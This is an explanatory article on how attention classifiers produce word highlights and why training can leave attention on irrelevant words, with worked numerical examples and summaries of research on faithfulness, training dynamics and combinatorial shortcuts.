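# Errors in learned attention parameters and the word highlights of neural text classifiers

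## How an attention classifier turns its parameters into highlighted words

A neural text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It computes the label using numbers called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusted repeatedly until the program's labels agreed with those of a large set of examples. Many of these classifiers include an attention mechanism, which divides a total of 1 among the words of the text and then averages the words' internal representations in those proportions. Because every word gets exactly one share, it is easy to colour the words by their shares and offer the coloured text as an explanation of the label. The most strongly coloured words are called the highlight.

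The attention mechanism began in machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added a small scoring network that gave each word of the source sentence a weight for each word of the translation. They displayed the weights as a grid of grey squares, which showed "zone" aligned with "Area" even though the two words are at opposite ends of their phrases. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer architecture out of attention and briefly suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret.

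Text classifiers adopted the heatmap along with the attention mechanism. Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM*, trained a classifier on 50,000 computer game reviews. As evidence that the model is interpretable, they printed heatmaps in which "stunning" and "terrible" stand out. That is a student project, but the practice is widespread. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe attention weights as still widely used for debugging and analysis, despite years of dispute over whether they explain a prediction at all.

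If the learned attention parameters are inaccurate, the classifier may highlight the wrong words, or arbitrary ones, and still predict the correct label. The easiest way to see how this can happen is to follow one sentence through the calculation.

### From words to a label

The simplest case is a classifier with a single layer of attention, similar to the one Jain and Wallace (2019) used in *Attention is not Explanation*. It first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. An encoder then turns the embeddings into states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each of the $T$ positions in the text. The encoder in this kind of model is usually a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the text once in each direction and joins the two results at every position.

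So $h_t$ represents word $t$ but also contains information about the rest of the sentence, especially the neighbouring words. An attention weight therefore refers to a word in its context, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out, which makes the weight less closely tied to the highlighted word itself.

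Next, the model computes an attention score $s_t$ for every position. The additive formula, which goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, is

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

and the scaled dot-product formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

$$s_t = \frac{q^\top k_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The query $q$ is the vector against which the model compares each state. In question answering it encodes the question. A review classifier has no question to encode, and Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that $q$ is then either one more trained parameter or simply absent. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with $d = 64$ a score of 8 or −8 would be nothing unusual,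 and one position would take nearly the whole total.

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

All weights are positive and they sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter (adding 5 to every score changes nothing), and a lead of 1 in score means a share about 2.7 times as large. The model then forms the weighted sum $c = \sum_t a_t h_t$ and a linear output $f = w^\top c + b$. If $f$ is above zero, the label is "positive". Because these last steps are linear, the output splits up by position:

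$$f = b + \sum_t a_t u_t, \qquad u_t = w^\top h_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the token contribution, the amount that position $t$ would add to the output if it had all the attention. Most possible problems with highlights arise because the reader sees $a_t$ but not $u_t$.

The attention parameters are the learned numbers in the score formula: $v$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and a trained $q$ in the additive version, and $W_K$ and $q$ in the dot-product version. The embeddings, the encoder and the output vector $w$ are learned in the same training but are not attention parameters. The encoder still influences the scores through $h_t$, so a score can be odd even when nothing is wrong with the attention parameters. *Repulsive Attention* (2020) also counts a transformer's value matrices as attention parameters, but these affect what a position contributes, not the share of attention it gets in that layer.

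An attention classifier may have very few attention parameters. Oktarian and colleagues report 4,929,027 trainable parameters for their game-review model, which is exactly the total if the encoder has two layers and there are 513 attention parameters, about one in ten thousand. Their formula also passes the scores through a tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1. As a result, no word can get more than about 7.4 times the attention weight of another, and no word in a 100-word review can get more than about 7 per cent of the total. A word's strong colour in a long review may therefore be due in large part to the colour scale.

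### One sentence, worked through

Take the review "the film was surprisingly dull", with invented numbers and $b = 0$.

| | the | film | was | surprisingly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score $s_t$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention weight $a_t$ | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Contribution to "positive" $u_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Weight × contribution | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | −1.07 |

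The exponentials of the scores are 1, 1.65, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They add up to 13.76, so the weight of "dull" is 7.39/13.76, or 0.54. The bottom row sums to −0.97, which gives a probability of about 27 per cent for "positive". The classifier labels the text "negative" and highlights "dull". The highlight is fair in this case because "dull" has the largest weight and is also the word that brings the output below zero.

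"Surprisingly" raises the output and "dull" lowers it, but a heatmap shows both in the same colour because attention weights have no sign.

### What changes in a transformer

In a transformer, each position has its own query, key and value, computed by the learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The model compares each query with all the keys, which gives a square table of weights with one row per position. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate units called heads. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues' translation model has 8 heads in each of 6 layers, so it produces 48 such tables for one sentence. Its query and key matrices contain 65,536 numbers per head, or a little over three million in all, compared with 513 in the game-review model.

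Transformer classifiers commonly add an artificial position, usually written CLS, whose final state goes to the output layer. The row of attention weights for the CLS query is the natural candidate for a highlight, but each head in each layer has its own row, and these rows can be merged in different ways. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) studied a one-layer classifier of this type and compared the two most common merging rules, the average and the maximum over heads. They warn that the two rules can lead to very different explanations. In their opening example, though, both rules ranked "popular" first in a review, while all the gradient-based and removal-based methods they tried ranked some other word first.

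Depth adds a further difficulty. By the upper layers each position is a mixture of many words, and the raw weights grow diffuse, as Mondal and Jagtap describe. Each layer also adds its result to its own input (a residual connection), so information can travel upwards without passing through attention. One common repair is attention rollout, for which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula

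$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of the layer's input that bypasses attention. Multiplying the tables gives each input word's share of the final CLS state. The formula treats each weight as the proportion in which a word is mixed in, and ignores the layers' other operations.

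### Three ways to score a word

A saliency score expresses how important a word was for one prediction. Attention weights are one source of these scores. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, class attention as a joint method because the explaining part trains together with the classifier. The other two families of methods are post hoc, which means they are applied to a model that has already been trained.

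Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when the embedding $x_t$ of a word changes slightly. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ is a vector, and its length or its average gives one number per word. Gradient times input instead takes the dot product $x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f$, which has a sign. Bastings and Filippova call the first sensitivity and the second saliency. The output may change a lot with any change at some position even though the word there adds little to it. If the states $h_t$ in the example are treated as the input and the weights are held fixed, the gradient at position $t$ is $a_t w$, so its length ranks the words exactly as attention does. Gradient times input gives $a_t u_t$, the bottom row of the table, which includes the contributions that the heatmap leaves out.

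In practice, the developer computes the gradient back to the embeddings and has to decide whether it should also pass through the attention step. Jain and Wallace blocked it from doing so. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between a neutral baseline text and the real one, because in a well-trained model the gradient at the real text alone may be close to zero.

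Removal methods take a word out and run the classifier again. In leave-one-out, a word's score is the output with the word minus the output without it. This example assumes that the states of the remaining words don't change. Removing "dull" raises the output from −0.97 to 0.22 and turns the label positive, so "dull" scores −1.19. Removing "surprisingly" lowers the output to −1.31, so it scores 0.34. Removing "the" also lowers the output, to −1.05. The word contributes nothing itself, but its 7 per cent of the attention goes to the other words, mostly to "dull".

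LIME, another removal method, deletes several words at once. It randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove and which ones, then replaces every occurrence of them with a placeholder for unknown words. It repeats this many times and records the classifier's output on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its saliency score.

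In the example, all these methods put "dull" first. They can rank words differently when the words with the highest weights are not those with the largest contributions. Lopardo and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a word has a high weight but a contribution of zero. Attention highlights the word, but it has no influence in their approximation of LIME for a one-layer model.

### Faithful, or merely convincing

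When two methods highlight different words, choosing between them depends on what a highlight is supposed to do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. The two are independent. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction is correct.

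Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between useful and accurate explanations with an imaginary heatmap that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the heatmap would contain no true information about how the classifier works.

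Asking people about highlights therefore does not test faithfulness. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles with the help of a very accurate transformer (average F1 score, a common accuracy measure, of 0.97). The highlights showed attention weights from its last layer, averaged over heads. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, the highlighted words received low reported averages, between 1.57 and 2.58, while the model's stated probability scored above 4. For systematic reviews, weights displayed as background shading got 2.58 and bars under the words got 1.75. Five people are a small sample, but the ratings changed with the style of display, so they evidently measure something other than whether the weights reflect the model's computation.

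Nobody can look up the true reasoning process either. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can test it only indirectly, and the tests rest on different assumptions. *Learning to Explain* (2026) instead concludes that word-removal tests are too compromised, partly because they feed the model unnatural text, and that agreement with human annotators is the more principled standard when people's understanding is at stake. It therefore trains its word scores on passages that people have marked.

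Training a scorer on human markings may be reasonable for a hospital that wants readable output. It is no use for finding errors in attention, because the scorer is rewarded for picking "dull" whether or not the classifier relied on that word. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a more modest aim. They argue that any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which texts.

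### What can count as an error

An error is normally a departure from a correct answer, but attention weights have no correct values to compare against. Bahdanau and colleagues trained their scoring network jointly with the rest of the translator, with no word alignments to copy. Similarly, the training data for an ordinary review classifier label the review as negative but don't specify whether "dull" should get a weight of 0.54 or 0.31. Annotators could supply target weights, but those would record how people read the sentence. An attention error therefore has to be defined relative to something else, and there are four candidates. In each of the following cases, the classifier still labels the example sentence "negative", so checking accuracy would not reveal the error.

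**Weight on irrelevant words.** Suppose training leaves "the" with a score of 2.5 instead of 0. It now gets 0.49 of the attention, and "dull" gets 0.30. The output is still negative, at −0.54, but the highlighted word is "the". Calling this an error requires knowing which words decide the label. Experimenters know this if they planted the deciding words themselves, but for ordinary reviews it is a matter of judgement, though often an easy one.

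Different attention weights can produce the same output. If the contributions stay as they are but "the" gets 0.515 of the attention, "dull" gets 0.485 and the other words get almost none, the output is still −0.97 to two decimals. Jain and Wallace found a real case in a negative film review, where the model's own weights singled out "waste" and a substitute pattern singled out "was", with an output of 0.01 both times. Because the output doesn't determine which pattern is right, it is a mistake to read the model's own pattern as the only possible account of its prediction.

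**Weights that depend on the training run.** Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. A second model, trained the same way with another seed and just as accurate, could give "surprisingly" a score of 2 and a contribution of −2, and "dull" a score of 1 and a contribution of 0.4, because the state at "surprisingly" also carries information about the next word. The output would again be −0.97, but the highlight would now be "surprisingly". Neither model is defective, but a reader who treats the highlight as a fact about the review would draw a different conclusion from each.

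**Weights changed by disturbing the parameters.** After training, someone may round the parameters to save memory, or add noise to them in an experiment. If this lowers the score of "dull" from 2 to 0.9, "surprisingly" now has the largest weight, 0.31 against 0.28 for "dull", and the output shrinks to −0.40. Here the new weights can be compared with the same model's weights before the disturbance, but this shows only that the highlight has moved, not whether the original highlight was faithful.

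## How training leaves attention on the wrong words

For the review "the film was surprisingly dull", one faulty version of the classifier gave "the" 0.49 of the attention but still labelled the review "negative". Training adjusts the attention parameters along with all the others, and it often corrects such faults. But the training data contain only labels, so the algorithm changes an attention score only as far as this improves the output. Once the output is good enough, the scores stay roughly where they are, whichever word has the highest.

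### The training signal on a single score

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the output disagrees with the label. Write $y = 1$ for "positive" and $y = -1$ for "negative". The usual loss for two labels is

$$L(f) = \log(1 + e^{-yf}), \qquad L'(f) = \frac{-y}{1 + e^{yf}}$$

The magnitude of the derivative $L'(f)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. In the original example, this probability is 0.27.

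Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly changes every parameter by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. What it does to the score $s_j$ of one word depends on how the output responds to that score. Raising $s_j$ increases the weight of word $j$ and takes weight from all the others, because the total remains 1:

$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial s_j} = a_t\,(\mathbf{1}[t=j] - a_j)$$

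The bracketed indicator is 1 if $t$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. Since $f = b + \sum_t a_t u_t$, the output changes by

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j u_j - a_j \sum_t a_t u_t = a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_t a_t u_t$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average contribution under the current attention weights. It equals $f$ when the constant $b$ is zero, as in the example, and the chain rule then gives the training signal:

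$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = L'(f)\, a_j\,(u_j - f)$$

Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to this derivative. For the original example, the push on each score is as follows.

| | the | film | was | surprisingly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a_j$ | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Contribution minus average, $u_j - f$ | 0.97 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 1.37 | −1.03 |
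| Push on the score, $-\partial L/\partial s_j$ | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.15 |

The score for "dull" rises because the word pulls the output towards the correct label more strongly than the average word does, and the scores for the other four words fall. Training also pushes the faulty version's scores in the right direction, by −0.10 for "the" and +0.16 for "dull". But each push is a product of three factors, and if any of them is close to zero, the score hardly moves.

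The factor $L'(f)$ is small when the classifier already classifies the example well. If training makes the output vector $w$ ten times as long while "the" still has 0.49 of the attention, the output goes from −0.54 to −5.4 and the probability of the wrong label drops to half a per cent. The push on "the" shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01, even though every contribution is now ten times as large. If $w$ doubles again, the push is about 0.0001. The longer output vector has made the prediction confident, so training now barely moves the attention.

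The factor $a_j$ makes the gradient on a word's score small when the word already gets little weight. If "dull" starts with a score of −4 instead of 2, its weight is 0.003 and the classifier wrongly answers "positive". The gradient on its score then has a magnitude of only 0.0035, about a fortieth of what it was in the table. The gradient on a word's contribution is $L'(f)\,a_j$, which is 0.24 for "surprisingly". The comparison is rough because scores and contributions come from different parameters, but changing what "surprisingly" contributes is clearly the easier repair. The encoder can do this by carrying over evidence from "dull", which corrects the label but leaves the highlight on "surprisingly".

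The last factor, $u_j - f$, is zero when a word's contribution equals the average. At the start of training, it is close to zero for every word if all the contributions are near zero. It can be zero again later if the encoder has copied the same evidence to every position, so the attention weights do not affect the output. It is also close to zero for any word that holds almost all the attention, because that word largely determines the average. The other words have tiny weights, so their signals are weak too. A classifier that settles early on one wrong word may therefore take a long time to shift its attention to others.

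In a real model, training also can't adjust each attention score independently. In the dot-product version, the gradient with respect to the query is $\sum_j (\partial L/\partial s_j)\, k_j/\sqrt{d}$, summed over all the words in all the training texts. Training therefore corrects the score of "the" in one review only if the correction is compatible with the changes needed for the other reviews.

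### What the classifier learns first

The signal on a score depends on differences between contributions, so some contributions have to develop before training can move attention in a useful direction. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) derived the same signal for a classifier without an encoder, which uses the embeddings as the states. Each word then has the same score and contribution wherever it occurs. They compared words frequent only in positive texts, words frequent only in negative texts, and neutral words that occur equally in both. During training, positive words develop large positive contributions and negative words large negative ones, while neutral words stay near zero. The contributions of words that indicate a label therefore differ from the average, and the scores of these words tend to rise, while the signal doesn't consistently raise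 or lower the scores of neutral words.

This is the desirable outcome, but Sun and Lu also found an effect that works against it. Their scores have the form $s_t = h_t^\top q/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant ($\sqrt d$ in the standard formula). Training moves the embeddings of positive words along the output vector $w$. If $q$ and $w$ point partly in the same direction, those embeddings also move along $q$, so the scores of positive words rise and those of negative words fall. If $q$ and $w$ point partly in opposite directions, the reverse happens. This side effect is proportional to $1/\lambda$ and the useful signal to $1/\lambda^2$, so the side effect is the larger of the two when $\lambda$ is large.

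Sun and Lu's experiments supported this. With 100-dimensional embeddings and $\lambda = 10$, both positive and negative words generally scored above neutral words on three datasets. With $\lambda = 100$ on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film-review sentences, positive words scored below neutral ones, so a heatmap could show "wonderful" paler than "film". Test accuracy on that dataset differed little, at 82.2 per cent with $\lambda = 10$ and 81.2 with $\lambda = 100$. On the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset it was 89.2 and 89.3. With a large $\lambda$ the weights are nearly equal, so the classifier in effect averages the contributions, which is enough to get the label right. When Sun and Lu added a penalty that kept $q^\top w$ small, positive and negative words again scored above neutral ones even at large $\lambda$, with no significant improvement in accuracy.

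The analysis assumes that each word is either strongly tied to one label or evenly spread over both, and the experiments examined only words close to these extremes. The analysis also concerns scores, and the weights can be misleading even when the scores are appropriate. In the text "is this progress", for example, all the scores were negative, and "progress" got the largest weight only because its score was the least negative.

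Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, tested the order of learning more directly, with an encoder in place. They fixed the attention weights at equal values, trained the rest of the classifier, and ranked the words of each text by how strongly the classifier would favour the correct label if that word had all the attention. Then they trained an ordinary classifier and checked how often its most attended word was in the top 5 per cent of that ranking. This happened in 53 per cent of IMDB reviews, 65 per cent of 20 Newsgroups posts and 39 per cent of AG News articles, compared with 5 or 6 per cent expected by chance. In the short Treebank sentences, it happened 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance.

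A classifier whose attention never learned anything thus contains much of the information that decides where attention will go. Agreement was 53 per cent rather than 100 partly because training runs vary. A second ordinary classifier, trained with another seed, reached 53 per cent agreement with the first only when its accuracy was 87 per cent, three points below its final value.

The reverse order does not seem to work. Snell and colleagues trained a small translation model to copy sequences of 40 words. When every sequence was a reordering of the same 40 words, word counts did not show which input word belonged to which output word, and some of the 20 training runs failed. When each sequence used 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, all the runs succeeded. The model could represent the solution in both cases, so the difference came from how training proceeded.

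If attention follows the contributions, it will do so even when the largest contribution comes from the wrong position. In another experiment by Snell and colleagues, a sequence of 40 symbols was positive whenever it contained the symbol "1", and the attention weights again stayed equal. Early in training, the state at "1" favoured "positive" most strongly. After much longer training, the state at the last position did, because the recurrent encoder had carried the evidence forward to it. If attention began to learn only then, its weight would shift to the last symbol, which is random.

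With three or more labels, even the best possible attention can avoid the word that most favours the correct label. Snell and colleagues construct a case with three words and three labels, where the first label is correct. The first word adds nothing to any label's score, so attending to it alone gives the correct label a probability of one third. The second word adds −10 to the second label's score and 5 to the third's, and the third word does the reverse. Attending to either of these words alone would make the correct label very improbable, but splitting attention equally between them puts both wrong labels at −2.5 and raises the correct label's probability to about 86 per cent. The heatmap would then mark two words that each favour a wrong label. Snell and colleagues say such cases are rare in real data. They cannot occur in the two-label classifier, because the best attention there always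 goes to the word with the most favourable contribution.

### Why attention can stop short, or turn the wrong way

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) reproduces this order in a setting simple enough to calculate every step. The task is to classify sequences of random vectors. Positive sequences contain a weak signal vector at a few randomly chosen positions, and negative sequences are pure noise. The classifier has one query $q$ and one output vector $w$, both starting at zero. After one step of gradient descent, $w$ points partly towards the signal, but $q$ is still exactly zero because all the contributions were equal. $q$ begins to move only on the second step.

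Training can move $q$ towards the signal or away from it. In a positive sequence, the vectors that contain the signal pull the output towards the correct label, so training pushes $q$ towards them. In a negative sequence, any vector that resembles the signal pulls the output towards the wrong label, so training pushes $q$ away from it. Which push is stronger depends on the proportion of positive sequences, the strength of the signal, the learning rates (the step sizes of gradient descent) and other settings. If the push from the negative sequences is stronger, $q$ points away from the signal and the informative positions get less attention than the noise.

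Barnfield and colleagues show that, for the logistic loss and a minority of positive sequences, a sufficiently high learning rate for the constant $b$ prevents this. The formula for the training signal suggests that this works because a strongly negative $b$ classifies the negative sequences correctly by itself, which makes their $L'(f)$ small and weakens their effect on $q$. The analysis covers only two training steps for $q$, so it remains open whether longer training would correct a misdirected query.

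Attention that starts in the right direction may still stop improving early. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) found that with ordinary weighted averaging, the part of the model that selects the relevant input improves quickly at first but falters later. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) examined a one-layer transformer and found that the final sharpness of attention depends on how fast two sets of parameters learn relative to each other. The query and key matrices decide the attention weights, and the value and output matrices turn the selected information into a prediction. If the value and output matrices learn fast enough, the loss is almost zero before attention becomes selective.

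They showed this by fixing the total attention on the informative words and training only the value and output matrices. With the usual two matrices, the loss came close to zero even when informative words received just 20 per cent of the attention. Above 40 per cent, the benefit of raising this share further quickly faded. When they merged the two matrices into one, the model learned more slowly, and raising the share kept helping over a much wider range.

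In an idealised version of the task with $M$ classes, the whole process reduces to two numbers. The informative words contribute $\mu_{OV}$ to the correct class, and $\mu_{QK}$ is their lead in attention score. If $\alpha$ is their total share of the attention, then

$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{dt} \;\propto\; \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}}{e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1}$$

This is the training signal from above in another form. The growth stops when the informative words have almost no attention ($\alpha$ near 0), when they have nearly all of it ($\alpha$ near 1), when they contribute no more than other words ($\mu_{OV}$ near 0), or when the examples are already well classified (a large denominator). While attention is far from saturated, $\mu_{OV}$ grows like the logarithm of training time. The lead in score grows like the square of that logarithm, multiplied by the ratio of the query-key learning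 rate to the value-output learning rate. In simulations, the loss went to zero with ratios of both 100 and 0.01, but nearly all the attention ended up on informative words when the ratio was 100, while attention stayed close to uniform when it was 0.01.

The effect also appeared on text. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained a one-layer model on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that make a post hateful. They trained it once in the ordinary way and once with the query-key learning rate 30 times as high. With the higher rate, test accuracy rose from 55.7 to 56.9 per cent, and the proportion of posts with a large share of attention on the marked words rose from 0 to 43.5 per cent. On a grammar task, where the model must make a verb agree with its subject, the same measure rose from 41.7 to 76.9 per cent and accuracy rose from 92.4 to 93.4 per cent.

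These are averages over five runs, and because the intervention changed only a learning rate, they are good evidence that an ordinary training setting can determine whether attention reaches the relevant words. On HateXplain, however, the relevant words are those that annotators marked, so the measure partly reflects plausibility. Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention is not necessarily a faithful explanation.

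### A task with a known right answer

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) measures how often attention misses the relevant part of an input, using data in which that part is known. Each example consists of several segments in random order. One foreground segment determines the label, and the remaining background segments are drawn independently of it. The training data includes the segments and the label but doesn't identify the foreground segment.

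In Pandey and colleagues' model, a focus network gives each segment a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A classification network then predicts the label from the weighted average of the segments. The researchers measured accuracy and, separately, the proportion of examples in which the foreground segment had the highest score. This proportion, the rate of correct focus, requires no human judgement about what looks relevant.

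The first experiment used points in a plane as segments, with nine points per example and 200 training examples. The model could reach 100 per cent accuracy in three ways while its focus was correct in only about 67 to 70 per cent of cases.

One of them can occur when the focus network confuses just one class with the background. The trained network scored the foreground above the background for two of the three classes but below it for the third. Examples of the third class therefore produced an average made up mostly of background, which differed enough from the foreground of the other two classes that the classification network learned to label it as the third class. A comparable news classifier might find the relevant words in articles about sport and politics, and label an article "weather" whenever its attention falls on background words. Every label would be correct, but a third of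 the highlights would be meaningless. The same model could have represented a perfect solution, but gradient descent didn't reach it.

In another arrangement of the points, the focus network could not focus correctly on every example, because it could only draw a straight line and no straight line separated the background from all three foreground classes. The classification network compensated for the faulty focus, and the two networks together still classified everything correctly.

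The remaining failure is what the factor $L'(f)$ would lead us to expect. Pandey and colleagues used six classes and a more powerful classification network, which could identify the class even from a plain average of all nine segments. The classification network learned to do this before the focus network had improved much, and after that little training signal remained to change the focus network. For three of the six classes, the focus network favored a background segment, although a simple rule would have picked the foreground every time.

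They then replaced the points with photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Each example contained one image of a car, plane or bird, which determined the label, and eight images from the other seven categories. Ordinary softmax attention reached 95.0 per cent accuracy and 79.8 per cent correct focus. So a background image had the highest weight in about a fifth of the examples, but the model mislabelled only about a twentieth.

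Focus tended to be wrong when attention was spread over many segments, so Pandey and colleagues tried methods that concentrate it. An entropy penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the weights spread out. Sparsemax replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. Spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of the squares. Hard attention uses a single segment instead of an average. The table gives the results, in per cent, on the photographs and on a larger set of artificial points.

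| | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: correct focus | Points: accuracy | Points: correct focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 98.9 | 77.8 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 99.1 | 77.3 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 98.6 | 77.1 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 96.2 | 71.8 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 97.3 | 12.1 |

Sparsemax raised correct focus by almost 12 percentage points on the photographs but did not raise it on the artificial points. Its advantage on the photographs disappeared when the model averaged internal features from the focus network's sixth layer instead of the images themselves, with softmax at 86.2 per cent correct focus and sparsemax at 85.5. Evidently, concentrating attention does not always make it more accurate. Sparsemax may even make an early mistake harder to correct, because a segment with a weight of exactly zero gets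 no training signal.

The hard-attention result on the points is difficult to interpret. The rate of 12 per cent is about what random choice among nine segments would give, yet the accuracy is 97 per cent. Pandey and colleagues describe a classification network that receives only the chosen segment at test time. If that is so, and the segment is usually background drawn without regard to the label, the accuracy should be far lower. The result on the photographs, where focus improved but accuracy fell by three percentage points, is more credible.

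These data are points and images, with exactly one relevant segment per example and independent background segments. A review usually contains several words that support its label, and the encoder mixes information between neighbouring words, so the rates of 67 to 80 per cent can't serve as estimates for text classifiers. The mechanism does carry over, because the training signal has the same form whatever the segments are.

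Learned attention is not arbitrary in general, either. In the same work, Pandey and colleagues checked an image-captioning model that had never received object locations. They compared its 20 most attended patches with the box outlining the object it was naming. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.43, compared with 0.24 for 20 random patches.

### When the pattern of weights gives away the label

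In the news example, the classifier uses the lack of focus in attention as evidence that the article is about weather. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this kind of signal a combinatorial shortcut. Later layers receive the words multiplied by their attention weights, so they can use the pattern of weights itself as information. In the extreme case the paper describes, attention marks the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, so the later layers only have to check which end is marked. Accuracy could be excellent even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the meaning of the words.

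This works only if the attention weights already depend on the label. They can do so when the query is computed from the whole text, and even when the query is fixed, because the encoder puts information about the whole text into each state. The attention step then does part of the classification and encodes the result in its output.

Bai and colleagues demonstrated this on IMDB reviews. They added the same four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The model could attend only to these and to the first five tokens of the text, but its query came from the entire review. Since the four added tokens are the same in every review, they carry no information about the label, and a faithful highlighter should ignore them. A version of the model whose later layers only added up the weighted word vectors put 68.0 per cent of its attention on "A" in positive reviews. In negative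 reviews, it put 0.1 per cent on "A" and 93.4 per cent on the other three added tokens together.

The split was consistent over ten training runs because of a small chance difference in the word vectors, which Bai and colleagues had taken from an existing collection and kept fixed. In those vectors, "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three letters are slightly closer to "bad". That difference was enough for the letters to work as a code for the verdict. The experiment was designed to bring out the effect, because the first five tokens of a review rarely reveal the verdict and attention had few useful tokens to focus on. It proves that a text classifier can learn the shortcut, but it doesn't show how common the shortcut is when attention can use every word.

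Bai and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with medical trials. To learn how informative each word is, the later layers would have to be trained on texts combined with random patterns of weights, just as a trial assigns treatments at random. In ordinary training, they receive each text only with the weights that the attention step computed for it. Those weights are related to the label, so the layers can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the weighting.

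They tested two remedies. Random attention pretraining first trains the later layers with random attention weights, then freezes them and trains only the attention step. Because the later layers haven't learned to read the label from the pattern of attention weights, attention can lower the loss only by finding informative words. Instance weighting keeps joint training but multiplies each example's loss by $P(y)/P(y \mid m)$, where $m$ is the pattern of attention weights and the denominator is the estimated probability of the label given the pattern alone. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the factor is 0.53 for an example whose pattern predicts the right label with 95 per cent certainty, and 10 for one whose pattern predicts the wrong label with the same certainty. After this correction, the pattern alone no longer predicts the label.

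The next table shows the percentage of attention on the four meaningless tokens. The recurrent model is a version whose later layers take account of word order.

| | Adding: positive reviews | Adding: negative reviews | Recurrent: positive reviews | Recurrent: negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.3 | 93.5 | 17.0 | 85.2 |
| Random attention pretraining | 6.9 | 20.6 | 2.6 | 15.7 |
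| Instance weighting | 6.5 | 6.7 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

Both remedies removed most of the misplaced attention. With instance weighting, the recurrent model still put a fifth of its attention on the added tokens, but the share was now almost equal for the two labels. In positive reviews it was slightly higher than before. This is expected because instance weighting removes the connection between pattern and label, and does not directly affect attention to tokens that are simply uninformative.

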